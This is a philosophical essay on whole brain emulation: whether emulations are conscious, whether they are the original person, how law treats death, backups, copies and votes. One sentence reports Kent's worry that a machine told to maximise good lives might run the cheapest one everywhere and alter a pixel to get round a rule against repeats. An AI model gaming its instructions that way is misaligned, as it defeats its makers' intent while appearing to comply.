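Asking an emulated adult whether it is conscious won't settle the question. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, illustrates why. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would by definition keep expressing enthusiasm.

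The same holds for reports of experience. When a woman says that her tooth hurts, processes in her brain cause her to say it. A faithful emulation goes through the corresponding processes and produces the same words. If it is possible for those processes to occur without experience, it would produce them either way. In terms of probability,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) ÷ P(report if not conscious).

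For a faithful emulation both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who initially thought the emulation was three times as likely to feel nothing as to feel something should still think so after a year of conversation.

An emulation's claim to be conscious would be no better evidence if the person scanned had been a sceptic. Suppose a philosopher who is certain that no program could be conscious agrees to a scan. The emulation wakes, judges that it sees colours, and announces that it was wrong. The philosopher's brain would have reached the same conclusion in those circumstances, so a faithful copy would reach it whether or not it experienced colours.

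An emulation's reports are still good evidence about other things. If it says it sold its house because it disliked the neighbours, it is probably the best authority on why it sold, as a human would be. Its conversation also helps to show that the copying worked. Anyone who thinks a successful emulation is more likely to be conscious than a botched one should therefore be more confident that this one is conscious.

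Chopra and White think it misguided to ask whether artificial agents have experiences. They argue that our only evidence of other humans' experiences is that people's reports agree, and they see no reason not to extend the same trust to machines. But as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, other people also have brains built much like our own, whereas an emulation shares only the organisation of those brains.

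An emulation's fidelity can at least rule out mimicry. ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, used a few stock templates to imitate a psychotherapist, and some users felt that it understood them. Ned Block imagined a billion people consulting a table to make a mannequin behave like a person. An emulation's reports would instead come from a process that matches, step by step, the one that produces human reports.

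Linssen and Koene propose checking at two levels whether an emulation matches the original person. Tests of the network compare the timing of the neurons' pulses, how much cells fire together, and how they respond to stimulation. Tests of behaviour cover language, planning, attention and memory, including memories that only the original would have. The emulation should match the original's scores rather than exceed them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. They regard even a full set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for establishing fidelity. They add that becoming an emulation might itself change someone's personality and goals, which is a reason to test immediately after the upload.

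Good results on these tests would be strong evidence of sapience, since they would show that the emulation could reason, communicate and describe itself. They would not establish sentience. The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that a working emulation need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that consciousness depends only on how a system functions. Chalmers's replacement argument is meant to support this view.

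An emulation that failed a test might teach researchers more than one that passed. Suppose an emulation matched its original on every other test but was baffled when anyone asked what pain felt like. The model would be missing something that leads humans to talk about experience. Researchers could add biological detail until the bafflement went away, and so learn which process in the brain produces such talk. They would still not know whether the repaired emulation felt pain, even though it described pain just as its original did.

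## Whether an emulation takes over the standing of the original

If the emulation in Case 1 is conscious and reasons as well as its original did, it would count as a person under most tests based on mental capacities. It might still not be the woman who died on the scanning table. Chalmers makes the point with an imaginary twin whose brain and body match his molecule for molecule. The twin has the same thoughts and experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

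The woman who was emulated had a house, a husband, a mortgage and an employment contract, and she may have committed a fraud that nobody had yet discovered. If the emulation is a person, it would have rights of its own, such as the right not to be killed. But it could claim her house only if it were her or had some other title to what was hers, and the same goes for her marriage, her debts and her guilt.

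### Theories of survival

The philosopher Eric Olson defends the view that each of us is an animal, and that we last as long as that animal does. In Case 1 the animal dies, so the emulation is somebody new, whatever it remembers. In Case 2 the animal survives. The man in Case 6 still has a body that breathes and digests, so the same animal seems to be there with a prosthesis in its skull, although someone who holds this view could doubt that an animal survives the loss of its whole brain. A related view ties survival to the living brain alone. It gives the same results in the first two cases, but implies that the man in Case 6 no longer exists by his last operation.

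The main rival is the psychological view, which goes back to Locke. On this view, someone survives if the right kind of continuity links her memories, beliefs and character to those of a later person. The woman in Case 1 would then survive as the emulation, and the man would survive his operations.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues against bodily theories with two stories about aliens. In the first, they warn you that a stroke tonight will dull your memory and end your career. They can make a perfect replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked wanted the replica to live. He adds that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live with the damage than die, so choosing the replica makes sense only if you expect to survive as the replica. In the second story, scientists discover that the aliens have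 been replacing everyone's body each night for as long as humans have existed. On a bodily theory, nobody is more than a day old. Walker expects that people would go on raising their children and using their driving licences. They probably would, but they would have good practical reasons to even if they believed the bodily theory, so this story is weaker than the first.

Case 2 is a problem for the psychological view. The woman at home and the emulation are both psychologically continuous with the woman who lay down on the table. If both were identical to her, they would be identical to each other, but they are not, since one is eating dinner while the other is running on a server. Philosophers have proposed several answers.

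On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. In Case 1 that being is the emulation, and in Case 2 it is the woman at home. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable, because whether the emulation is the woman then depends on what happened to a different body.

Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of one brain into two bodies, each of which wakes up with the original's memories. The original can't be identical to both. But she would have survived if only one half had worked, and it is hard to see how the other half working too could amount to death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the psychological relation, which can hold between one person and several successors, rather than identity. The woman in Case 2 has that relation to both claimants, which may console her before the scan. But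 they can't both own the whole house, and as Chalmers points out, the relation leaves open whether both have the same rights afterwards.

Walker borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty *tokens* of one *type*. *Hamlet* is also a type, so anyone can still read it even though Shakespeare's manuscript has been lost. Walker suggests that a person is both a token and a type. The token is a particular body, and the type is a psychology that several bodies can share. A destructive scan destroys the woman's token but preserves her type. In Case 2 she has the better claim because she keeps both, while the emulation shares only her type.

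Walker's account explains why people might hesitate over a scan and still go through with it, but it is less useful to a court. A type cannot enter into a contract such as a mortgage. People also change, unlike the text of *Hamlet*, and after ten years in different careers the woman and the emulation may have little psychology in common. Walker sets this problem aside by considering the copies at the instant they wake, but claimants would come to court later than that.

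Under Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, a person who is scanned can survive along two branches. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, supporters of this view believe that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that terminating either would be a death. Others in the field think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be acceptable if the memories persist elsewhere.

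| Theory | Case 1: the scan destroys the brain | Case 2: the original lives on | Case 6: part-by-part replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of us is an animal | The woman dies | She is the one at home | The man probably survives |
| Psychological continuity | She survives | Both qualify, so the theory needs a further rule | He survives |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She is the one at home | He survives |
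| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |
| Walker | Her type survives and her token does not | The one at home has both; the emulation has only the type | His type survives, and his token too if the token is his body |
| Branching identity | She survives | She continues as two people | He survives |

### Is gradual replacement safer?

Gradual replacement of the brain fares well in almost every row of the table. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month for a hundred months. One month's change seems too small to make someone a different person, so the person at the end should be the same as the person at the beginning. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive this process, which he calls the safest method, but he is unsure whether anyone would survive a destructive scan.

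Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the preference for gradual replacement is a mistake. They first remove an irrelevant difference between the procedures by supposing that engineers use the scan to build an artificial brain, neuron for neuron, rather than run it on an ordinary computer. This brain matches the product of gradual replacement atom for atom. Wiley and Koene then connect the two procedures through a third, instantaneous replacement, in which a tiny device beside each neuron learns its behaviour and a master switch transfers the work of all the neurons to the devices at once.

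Instantaneous replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Scan-and-copy may produce a new brain across the room, while instantaneous replacement puts the devices in the patient's own head. But a device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function moves some 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Over billions of neurons, these distances add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks that distance matters must either name a cutoff beyond which the patient dies or accept that survival fades with distance. If it fades, one of two identical brains might be 80% the original person and the other 30%, only because the second was built further away.

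The last step compares instantaneous with slow replacement, and again no particular rate seems to separate life from death. Even the "slow" procedure is quick, since finishing in a hundred days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day means replacing a million every second. Wiley and Koene conclude that either all three procedures preserve identity or none does.

Wiley and Koene distinguish this from the puzzle of the heap, which it resembles. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is only where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all.

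The reply is fair, but the argument has a weaker point. It relies heavily on the procedures making the same object, and identity often depends on an object's history as well as its make-up. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, most people would call the result the same ship, whereas an exact duplicate built from scratch would be another ship. Chalmers suggests that a pessimist could draw the same distinction for brains, since in gradual replacement the person continues from each intermediate brain to the next. Wiley and Koene would dismiss this as an extra fact that nobody could detect. But nobody could detect the survival they hope for either, because a perfect copy behaves the same whether or not the original lives on in it.

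Someone who believes that we are animals can also distinguish the cases without appealing to microns or seconds, because the man in Case 6 keeps a living body, unlike the woman in Case 1. The argument is much stronger against those who hold a psychological view. They have little reason to pay more for the slow operation, though the argument does not show that they would survive either one.

### What people believe

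Professional philosophers tend to think uploading is fatal. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report a 2020 online survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, about a quarter of those invited. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)", 54% accepted or leaned towards "death", 27% accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 19% gave other answers.

Yet the psychological view was the most popular theory of personal identity in the same survey, with 44% against 19% for the biological view. Opinion was also more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival. Some people answered only one of the two questions, but the difference suggests that some philosophers object to the computer more than to the copying. A respondent who thinks that an emulation would feel nothing has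 reason to answer "death" whatever her theory of identity. The 54% therefore combines doubts about consciousness with doubts about survival, and the figures don't show how many philosophers would deny that a *conscious* emulation was the original.

People who work on preserving bodies and brains are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts* reports a survey of them from April to June 2025, which 22 of the 46 people invited completed. Respondents were asked whether the best possible whole brain emulation would revive them. Thirteen mostly or fully expected a real revival with continuity of experience, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected no such revival. That is 73% in favour and 23% against, though each respondent accounts for more than four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that most respondents had chosen a career that makes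 sense only if some kind of revival is possible.

Neither survey asked ordinary people, whose opinions would matter more to a legislature. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments with 656 Americans to test whether people accept the rule that one person can't be in two places at once. In the first, a man named Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of the fifty people who read this version, 70% chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. When asked where Derek was, 56% ticked both planets, compared with 2% of those who read a version with a single traveller.

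The result held when surgeons put the halves of Derek's brain into two bodies. It also held when the travellers were only fetching a shirt and a pair of trousers, which removed any wish to spare his family. In another version the two figures stayed away for a second, an hour or a week, and 82% agreed at least somewhat that the same person had fetched both garments. It made no difference how long they stayed away, or whether one figure gained five pounds while the other lost five.

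These answers fit branching identity, or Walker's types, better than they fit the assumptions of most philosophers. They don't transfer easily to the six cases, because all the travellers had biological bodies and no original stayed behind on Earth to dispute their identity. Nobody had to decide which figure owned Derek's flat, and people who say that Derek is in two places may still refuse to let him borrow twice against the same salary.

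### A death certificate, an estate and a claimant

Someone has to settle the legal question of what happens to the house in Case 1, even if philosophers still disagree about the case. Most US states have adopted the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) with little or no change. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it after ventilators made it possible to keep a body breathing when the brain had stopped working. Under the Act, someone is dead after either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Doctors must apply accepted medical standards.

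A lawyer for the emulation might start with the second half of the definition, arguing that although the woman's brain is in slices, its functions haven't ceased because a computer now carries them out. The lawyer might also turn to the word "irreversible", which the Act does not define, as Bernat (2023) points out in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*. Bernat takes an irreversible loss to be one that available technology cannot restore, and a permanent loss to be one that will not be restored, because the function won't restart by itself and doctors won't try to restart it. If emulation became available, the lawyer could argue that the loss of a scanned brain's functions was no longer irreversible.

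The argument fails on the first half of the definition, because the woman's heart and lungs have stopped for good and nothing on the server circulates blood. Either half is enough, so she is legally dead even if a court accepts everything the lawyer has said about her brain. The lawyer would have a better case under a statute that Bernat and his colleagues proposed soon after the Act appeared. Its only criterion for death was the loss of the brain's functions, and a stopped heart was just a test for that loss.

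Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" would not save her either. The drafters considered making that change throughout, according to TMA and THA (2023), two Texas health-care associations that commented on a draft revision. Bernat reports that Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission behind the Act, later said they had meant "permanent" all along. If a scan were stored, a test of permanence for brain functions might depend, oddly, on whether anybody planned to run the file. The revision has stalled in any case. By January 2024 its leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), were calling the effort paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?*

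The word "functions" decides whether the man in Case 6 is legally dead. His circulation never stops, so he could be dead only under the second half of the definition, and by the end he has no biological brain. If the Act protected brain tissue itself, he would be legally dead even while he sat at his desk. But the presidential commission understood brain functions as things a doctor can observe, such as breathing, movement and reflexes. A doctor would observe all of these in him, so on the natural reading of the Act he is legally alive.

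In Case 1, the procedure makes the woman legally dead and also produces a claimant to her estate. Suppose she left everything to her husband. Her will takes effect, her life insurance pays out, and he is free to marry again. A week later an operator starts the emulation, which claims the house. If the emulation is the woman, she never stopped owning the house, and the insurer has paid for a death that didn't happen. If it is someone else, it has her memories but owns nothing. Under the Act, the technicians have also killed a patient, and her consent would not normally excuse them.

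Many countries already have rules for a somewhat similar case, in which a missing person turns up alive after a court has declared her dead. She can usually recover at least some of her property, though not always her marriage. But her return proves the declaration wrong, whereas an emulation's arrival doesn't change the medical facts of the original's death. A legislature could avoid the metaphysical question by making the emulation a successor, which would take over both the original's property and her debts without any finding that the two are the same person. Companies routinely do this when they merge. Succession would work well for a mortgage but badly for a marriage, because the husband did not agree to be married to a successor.

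In Case 2 nobody dies, so there is no estate to inherit. Chalmers finds it natural that the biological survivor keeps the original's possessions and friends, while the emulation has some rights but no claim to these. A closest-continuer rule would have the same effect. The metaphysical objection to that rule is that a person's identity should not depend on who else exists. This objection has much less force against the rule as law, because legal rights often do depend on who else exists. For example, a daughter's share of an estate shrinks if she has a brother, even though he doesn't change who she is.

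The surviving original might use the emulation as a tool. Kauppi (2021), in *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis on Finnish law, concludes that people could already enter into agreements through an emulation of themselves if the transaction doesn't require a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses. Unlike a power of attorney, whose contents are fixed, an emulation can respond to circumstances that its original never foresaw. It can do this because it can think, which is also the reason to doubt that anyone may use it as a tool. If the emulation is a person, she is working as an unpaid agent and may disagree with the contract.

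### Restored from a backup

An emulation that has a house and a job could lose them in a new way, by being restored from an old file after an accident. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel 2026) describes such a case. Its characters are artificial people rather than emulations, but the difficulties are the same.

Schwitzgebel describes a woman, Shriya, who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later she is restored from a file that is five months old. To Shriya-2 it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel asks whether her friends should mourn, and notes that the answer seems to depend on the age of the file. Losing five months resembles amnesia, but losing everything since she was five years old would be much more like death. He concludes that death and being the same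 person would become matters of degree.

Schwitzgebel lets Shriya-2 keep what Shriya owned, since this "death" is not enough for anyone else to inherit. Promises are harder to settle. In July, Shriya agreed to give some lectures in China, but Shriya-2 has no memory of agreeing and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps go if the backup was five months old, maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if she has come back as a child. The organisers might reasonably object that they relied on the promise and sold seats, and that the age of a backup they had never heard of is irrelevant. A contract still binds a company after everyone who negotiated it has left, and Shriya's contracts could bind Shriya-2 in the same way, except for work she can no longer do.

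Then suppose that Shriya also committed a crime in July. Shriya-2 never decided to commit it and never had any memory of it. Schwitzgebel defends her by imagining that someone had installed the March file in a second body straight away, and that this duplicate had lived her own life ever since. Nobody would blame the duplicate for what the original Shriya did in July. Shriya-2 differs from the duplicate only because she was installed later, and the delay can't make her guilty.

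If the comparison with the duplicate clears Shriya-2 of the crime, she also loses her claim to the salary that Shriya earned between March and August and to anything Shriya bought with it, because the duplicate would have had no claim to them. She could answer that property needs an owner and nobody has a better claim than she does, whereas a crime can go unpunished. That answer is reasonable for her furniture, but not for the proceeds of the crime. A court could make her return stolen money without holding her guilty of the theft, as it might with anyone who received it innocently.

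If Shriya-2 faced no punishment for Shriya's crimes, people would be tempted to commit crimes and escape punishment through a copy. Someone could save a backup on Monday, rob a bank on Tuesday, hide the money and arrange to be restored from Monday's file. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's essay argues on these grounds that Shriya-2 must face punishment. Otherwise, if Shriya doesn't mind whether she goes on as herself or as Shriya-2, she can commit crimes and then convert.

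Walker described the same problem in 2011. In his example, McCoy and Hatfield have invented a replicating machine and want to kill each other. McCoy believes that he would survive replication, and Hatfield believes that it would kill him. If the law adopts a bodily theory, McCoy can shoot Hatfield and step into the machine. The police must then record a murder followed by a suicide, and the replica goes free because it is legally a new person. If the law adopts the psychological theory, McCoy expects to go to prison in his new body and Hatfield expects to die in the machine, so neither has a reason to try this plan. Walker thinks that when the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, such consequences are a legitimate reason to prefer the psychological theory.

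They are a good reason for a law but not evidence about who survives. A legislature could make replicas answer for their originals' crimes without settling that question. It would then have to justify punishing someone who may have done nothing, and the two stories differ here. McCoy's replica remembers planning the murder and stepping into the machine to get away with it, while Shriya-2 woke up with the mind she had in March. If she had formed no plan by then, punishing her would deter others by harming someone who neither committed the crime nor chose the restoration.

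The date of the plan therefore seems more important than the date of the crime. The bank robber had already decided on the robbery when he saved Monday's file, so the restored robber wakes up with both the intention and the scheme for escaping the consequences. A court could hold him responsible for both. Someone who saved an innocent file in March, turned to crime in July and only then thought of restoring it would still escape punishment. A legislature could close that gap by forbidding operators to restore anyone under investigation from a file older than the alleged crime, at least while a more recent one exists. After a real accident there may be no more recent file, and refusing to use the old one would amount to a death sentence for an untried suspect.

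## How many persons a set of copies contains

Restoring Shriya from a backup leaves only one Shriya at a time. In Case 3, an operator starts the same scan a thousand times, producing a thousand emulations with the same woman's memories. If an emulation can be a person, someone has to decide whether this adds one person to the population or a thousand. For humans, counting bodies, streams of experience or birth registrations gives the same total.

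### Four ways to count

One could count each separate run of the program as a person, so that a thousand copies would be a thousand persons from the first moment. But engineers sometimes run the same calculation on several machines at once in case one fails. If an operator ran a single emulation on three machines for this reason, it would count as three persons, even though the emulation's friends met only one. *Replication Ethics* raises the further difficulty that a single run is hard to define, because one could regard each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side, and so the computer as several computers.

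Another method is to count distinct streams of experience, treating streams with identical contents as one. At first, a thousand copies share one stream. They have a thousand streams within seconds if they wake in different rooms, but still only one after a year if they wake in identical virtual rooms and no noise enters the computation.

On the view that memories and character make a person, copies are still one person after ten minutes, because they share practically everything. After a year they may have different jobs and politics, and the count depends on how much difference makes them separate persons. Whatever the threshold, copy A may be similar enough to B to count as the same person, and B to C, while A and C are too different, and then no number of persons fits all three comparisons.

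A government could also count persons by their entries in a register, as it does with companies. This would give a definite total on any date, but officials would still need a rule for how many entries a set of copies should get.

| Unit | At the moment of copying | After ten minutes | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, if all still run |
| Distinct stream of experience | 1 | 1,000, or 1 in identical surroundings without noise | The same |
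| Shared memory and character | 1 | 1 | Depends on the threshold |
| Legal registration | None yet | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Some philosophers would start the table before the scan. On the "multiple occupancy" view, a thousand persons already shared the woman's body then, and they separated afterwards. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, argue that this view has strange consequences for anyone trying to maximise total welfare, summed person by person. A headache she had years before the scan would count a thousand times, so a doctor with one aspirin should give it to whichever patient will later have the most copies.

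Copies may also need to decide how to count themselves when they judge probabilities. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson adapts a puzzle from Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a coin while you are unconscious in a white room. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. You wake in a white room and have to bet on the coin. The odds for heads are a thousand to one if every copy counts, or one to one if the number of copies makes no difference.

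Most people prefer even odds. Suppose that on heads 999 of the thousand rooms are blue, and you wake in a white one. Someone who gave even odds before should now favour tails by a thousand to one, because on heads they would probably have woken in a blue room. Someone who favoured heads by a thousand to one should now give even odds. If we count distinct streams instead, and the blue rooms are all alike, heads produces only two streams, one white and one blue, so the odds are two to one for tails.

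Different purposes may call for counting different units. A doctor relieving pain needs to know how much experience there is, whereas a court may care more about memory and character. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibilities and rights, for example in their reputation or intellectual property. They reason that two copies may resemble each other more than an old woman resembles herself at twenty, and the law holds her responsible for what she did then.

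### The value of identical lives

The choice between processes and streams matters most if the copies never diverge. Kent designed a thought experiment about this. Alice, Bob and some others are twenty-one and terminally ill, but their brains are intact and technicians have just enough time to scan them. Afterwards there are four options:

- run Alice's life *N* times, all at once;
- run Alice's life *N* times, one after another;
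- run the lives of *N* different people, all at once;
- run the lives of *N* different people, one after another.

Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and remain the people whose brains were scanned, even when several run together. Each lives in a rich simulated world, with company, and all the lives are equally good. The computers are sealed off, so nobody outside observes the emulations or gains anything from them, and the only reason to run these lives is that they are good in themselves. The software is deterministic, and any chance events come from one prepared list, so every run of Alice's life is identical.

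Kent finds no reason to prefer running lives simultaneously to running them in sequence, provided all will finish. Choosing between *N* runs of Alice and one run each of *N* different people is harder. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *NV*, and the runs of Alice take fewer resources because they need only one scan. Kent sets two intuitions against this sum: *replication inferiority*, that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives, and *replication futility*, that they are worth no more than one run.

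Two views lead to futility. One is that each run has its own experiences, but repeating them adds nothing once the universe contains Alice's life. The other is that there is only one set of experiences, however many machines produce it. Kent notes that the second view suits people who think consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, because the number of machines is not part of that description.

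Bostrom and Shulman also think that the right computation is enough for consciousness, yet they hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal, and that the additional experience has exactly the same character. This is a good answer to the second argument for futility, since a second machine might increase the amount of an experience without changing its nature. But it does not follow that the two runs are two persons. In their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), they say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They could accept that the two runs are one person who has twice as much experience.

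Futility is harder to believe about suffering, which Kent's example leaves out. If repeating a good life adds nothing, repeating a terrible one presumably adds nothing either, so an operator who had tortured one emulation could run the same torture a thousand more times without making matters worse. Futility is stranger still if the universe is infinite because, as Aaronson points out, there would almost certainly be other planets nearly identical to Earth, with the same people on them. Every human life might then already be a repeat, and saving one would add nothing.

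Inferiority is more plausible. Kent admits that the usual explanation for diminishing value does not support it. People tire of oranges by the eleventh, but nobody meets the eleventh Alice, and she doesn't remember the other ten. Fairness may be a better reason, since *N* runs of Alice give her *N* lives and everyone else none. Kent also finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. Kent reads Parfit as leaning the same way. Parfit noticed that dividing into two people would double the years he had left, but still judged division only about as good as ordinary survival.

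If identical lives lose value through repetition, nearly identical lives should too. Suppose that in one run a single pixel of Alice's vision is briefly the wrong shade. It would be odd if that glitch turned a worthless repeat into a life of full value. Kent therefore looks for a measure *d* of the difference between two lives such that

if *d*(*L*, *L*′) < *ε*, then |*V*(*L*) − *V*(*L*′)| < *δ*(*ε*),

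where *δ*(*ε*) shrinks to zero as *ε* does. This says only that similar lives have similar values when taken singly. One also needs a function *V*(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ) for the value of a whole set, with a discount for similarity, and Kent doesn't supply one. Kent's worry is practical. A machine with instructions to maximise the number of good lives might find the cheapest one and run it everywhere, and if its makers told it that exact repeats don't count, it might vary a pixel.

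A discount for similarity could do harm if people applied it to one another. Someone might claim that suburban lawyers, or the members of a despised minority, are all alike and so matter less. Kent urges strong caution and suggests treating the distance between any two living humans as infinite for all practical purposes.

The argument is also weaker in Case 3 than it first appears, because Kent compares whole lives and the thousand copies are identical only at the start. If they are about to leave for different cities, their lives will differ a great deal. Deleting 999 of them in the first second would then prevent 999 different lives, so even someone who accepts futility has no reason to do it.

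### Do copyable minds matter less?

An operator might still think deletion matters little because one copy would remain. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from duplicability. Their main reply is that engineers could make an artificial mind unique. That reply does not cover an emulation with copies, and for such minds they accept part of the objection. Suppose someone splits into five, each with all the memories from before, and one of the five dies after ten minutes. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this death is less of a tragedy than the death of someone who never split. A person who plans to split might therefore reasonably assign one of the five a dangerous job.

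Their judgement seems right about what the world loses, which is ten minutes of memories and one possible future. The copy that dies may see it differently, because she remembers a whole life and expects to continue it. It may not comfort her that four other people will continue lives like hers. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention Grau's suggestion that copyable minds might have a weaker sense of where one self ends and another begins, which could make it easier to justify sacrificing one for the others. An emulation would wake up with the ordinary human sense of self, so the suggestion would not apply to it unless engineers first changed that sense.

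The ability to split into copies can also make a death worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an eighty-year-old woman who has ten years left with an artificial twin who has a thousand. The twin's death is arguably the greater loss, and possibly greater still if the twin could have split into a thousand people with a thousand years each.

In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, argues that no AI can be conscious or have moral status, however intelligent it becomes and however well it simulates human behaviour. The argument is that software can be copied, reset and repeated without end, whereas an organism organises itself, accumulates experiences that nobody can undo, and cannot be paused. Belrose also rejects the principles of substrate and ontogeny non-discrimination because materials and history often matter. For example, breadsticks are unsuitable for building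 bridges, and only its history distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery.

These analogies are weak. Breadsticks make bad bridges because they break, whereas the substrate principle covers only beings that already function and feel alike. A banknote's history matters because people agree to accept notes from a particular source, but a toothache doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Resetting also proves little. Some sedatives prevent patients from forming memories, but forgetting pain felt during an operation doesn't mean the patient never felt it.

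Belrose's argument depends on copying, and Case 2 is a problem for it. The scan copies the woman's mind and she walks home unharmed. If anything that can be copied is unconscious, the invention of the scanner would show that she had never been conscious. Belrose could answer that the scanner copies only an abstract pattern, while the woman is a living process. That answer is consistent, but it makes consciousness depend on being alive rather than on being impossible to copy, so the argument becomes a version of the biological view that Seth defends.

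Belrose also fears that granting AIs rights will lead people, step by step, to let AIs replace humanity, since AIs can reproduce so much more easily. This is a reason to be careful about granting rights, but it isn't evidence about whether an emulation feels anything.

### What physics might forbid

Aaronson's proposal to treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder rests on a wider objection to irreversible loss. He opposes destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks the loss is worse when they are more valuable or harder to replace. On this view, deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, because the owner can restore it. If nobody can ever back up a living brain, every human is a last copy, so killing one is always the more serious wrong.

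The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out any machine that perfectly copies an unknown quantum state, might make such backups impossible. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, but he speculates that chaos may amplify tiny quantum events, for example in a neuron's sodium channels, until they affect which neurons fire. If some of those events were so unpredictable that nobody could reliably assign them even probabilities, a scan would miss something that influences what a person does. He calls the unpredictable elements "freebits" and traces them back to the state of the early universe. He remains sceptical of the idea, but presents it as one that science could refute.

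Several discoveries would refute the idea that quantum events make people's decisions unpredictable, even in probability. Scientists might learn to predict people as well as they predict comets, or at least to give accurate probabilities for everything people do. They might also find that the early universe had a simple, complete description from which one could in principle calculate those probabilities. A quantum event might plausibly influence a decision ten seconds later, but the idea becomes absurd if the effect takes a year. The idea also fails if the event leaves other traces that a machine could measure without disturbing the brain, or if all the relevant quantum states result from earlier large-scale facts that somebody could have recorded.

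For brain emulation, the important issue is whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". Such a layer would be a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought, work like an ordinary digital computation, and register quantum events only as random noise. It resembles the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's method needs. Case 2 could test this. If the woman went home unharmed and her emulation then gave accurate probabilities for all her choices, her brain would have been copyable all along and the moral difference would disappear.

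Even if the idea were correct, being impossible to copy could not be enough for moral status, because the unknown quantum state of a pebble can't be copied either. Aaronson's rule depends on the value of what is lost. It implies that some human deaths are worse than some deletions, but it doesn't show that emulations matter less in any other respect.

### An election won by copying

Suppose a proposal fails by 55 votes to 45. Before a second vote, one of its supporters makes twenty copies of herself. If every copy votes as she does, the proposal passes by 65 to 55. An opponent could respond by copying himself, and the result would soon depend on who could afford more computers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

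**One vote per original.** The supporter and her copies would share one vote, 1/21 each, and the proposal would fail by 55 to 45 again. This works well on the day after copying. Thirty years later, the twenty-one may have different families and opinions, but each would still have less than 5% of a vote. The rule also makes sabotage possible, because an enemy could steal a woman's scan, start twenty copies and leave her with almost no vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever *creates* the copies should share voting power with them, which would protect her. But a company has no vote to share, so any copies it made would get none.

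A five-year waiting period before copies could vote would prevent anyone from deciding next week's election by copying, but someone who planned ahead could still decide a later one. The wait would give the copies time to diverge, so they might no longer vote as a bloc, but a person with very stable loyalties could produce twenty more people who keep the same loyalties.

Shulman and Bostrom mention limiting copying through permits issued under a quota, or through a bond, posted before a copy is created, that would cover its needs. A limit reduces the advantage of copying without removing it. If everyone may make one copy and only the 45 supporters do so, they win by 90 to 55. Limits also restrict a freedom to reproduce that most people now take for granted. Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether humans would accept them in the same position. They expect that most societies would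 restrict the practice if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

The best arrangement is probably for a copy to share its creator's vote at first and receive a full vote after a long wait, with a limit on copying so that people can't gain votes by making many copies and waiting. The limit would need effective enforcement, because any illegal copies would still have a claim to vote.

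### Benefits and minds that merge

A mind that can split and then merge creates a further problem. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine one that is a single being on 31 October and divides into a million on 1 November. Each of the million claims unemployment benefit and receives a cookie, and each votes on 2 November. On 3 November they merge into one being, which remembers all million lives, owns a million cookies and looks forward to its candidate taking office.

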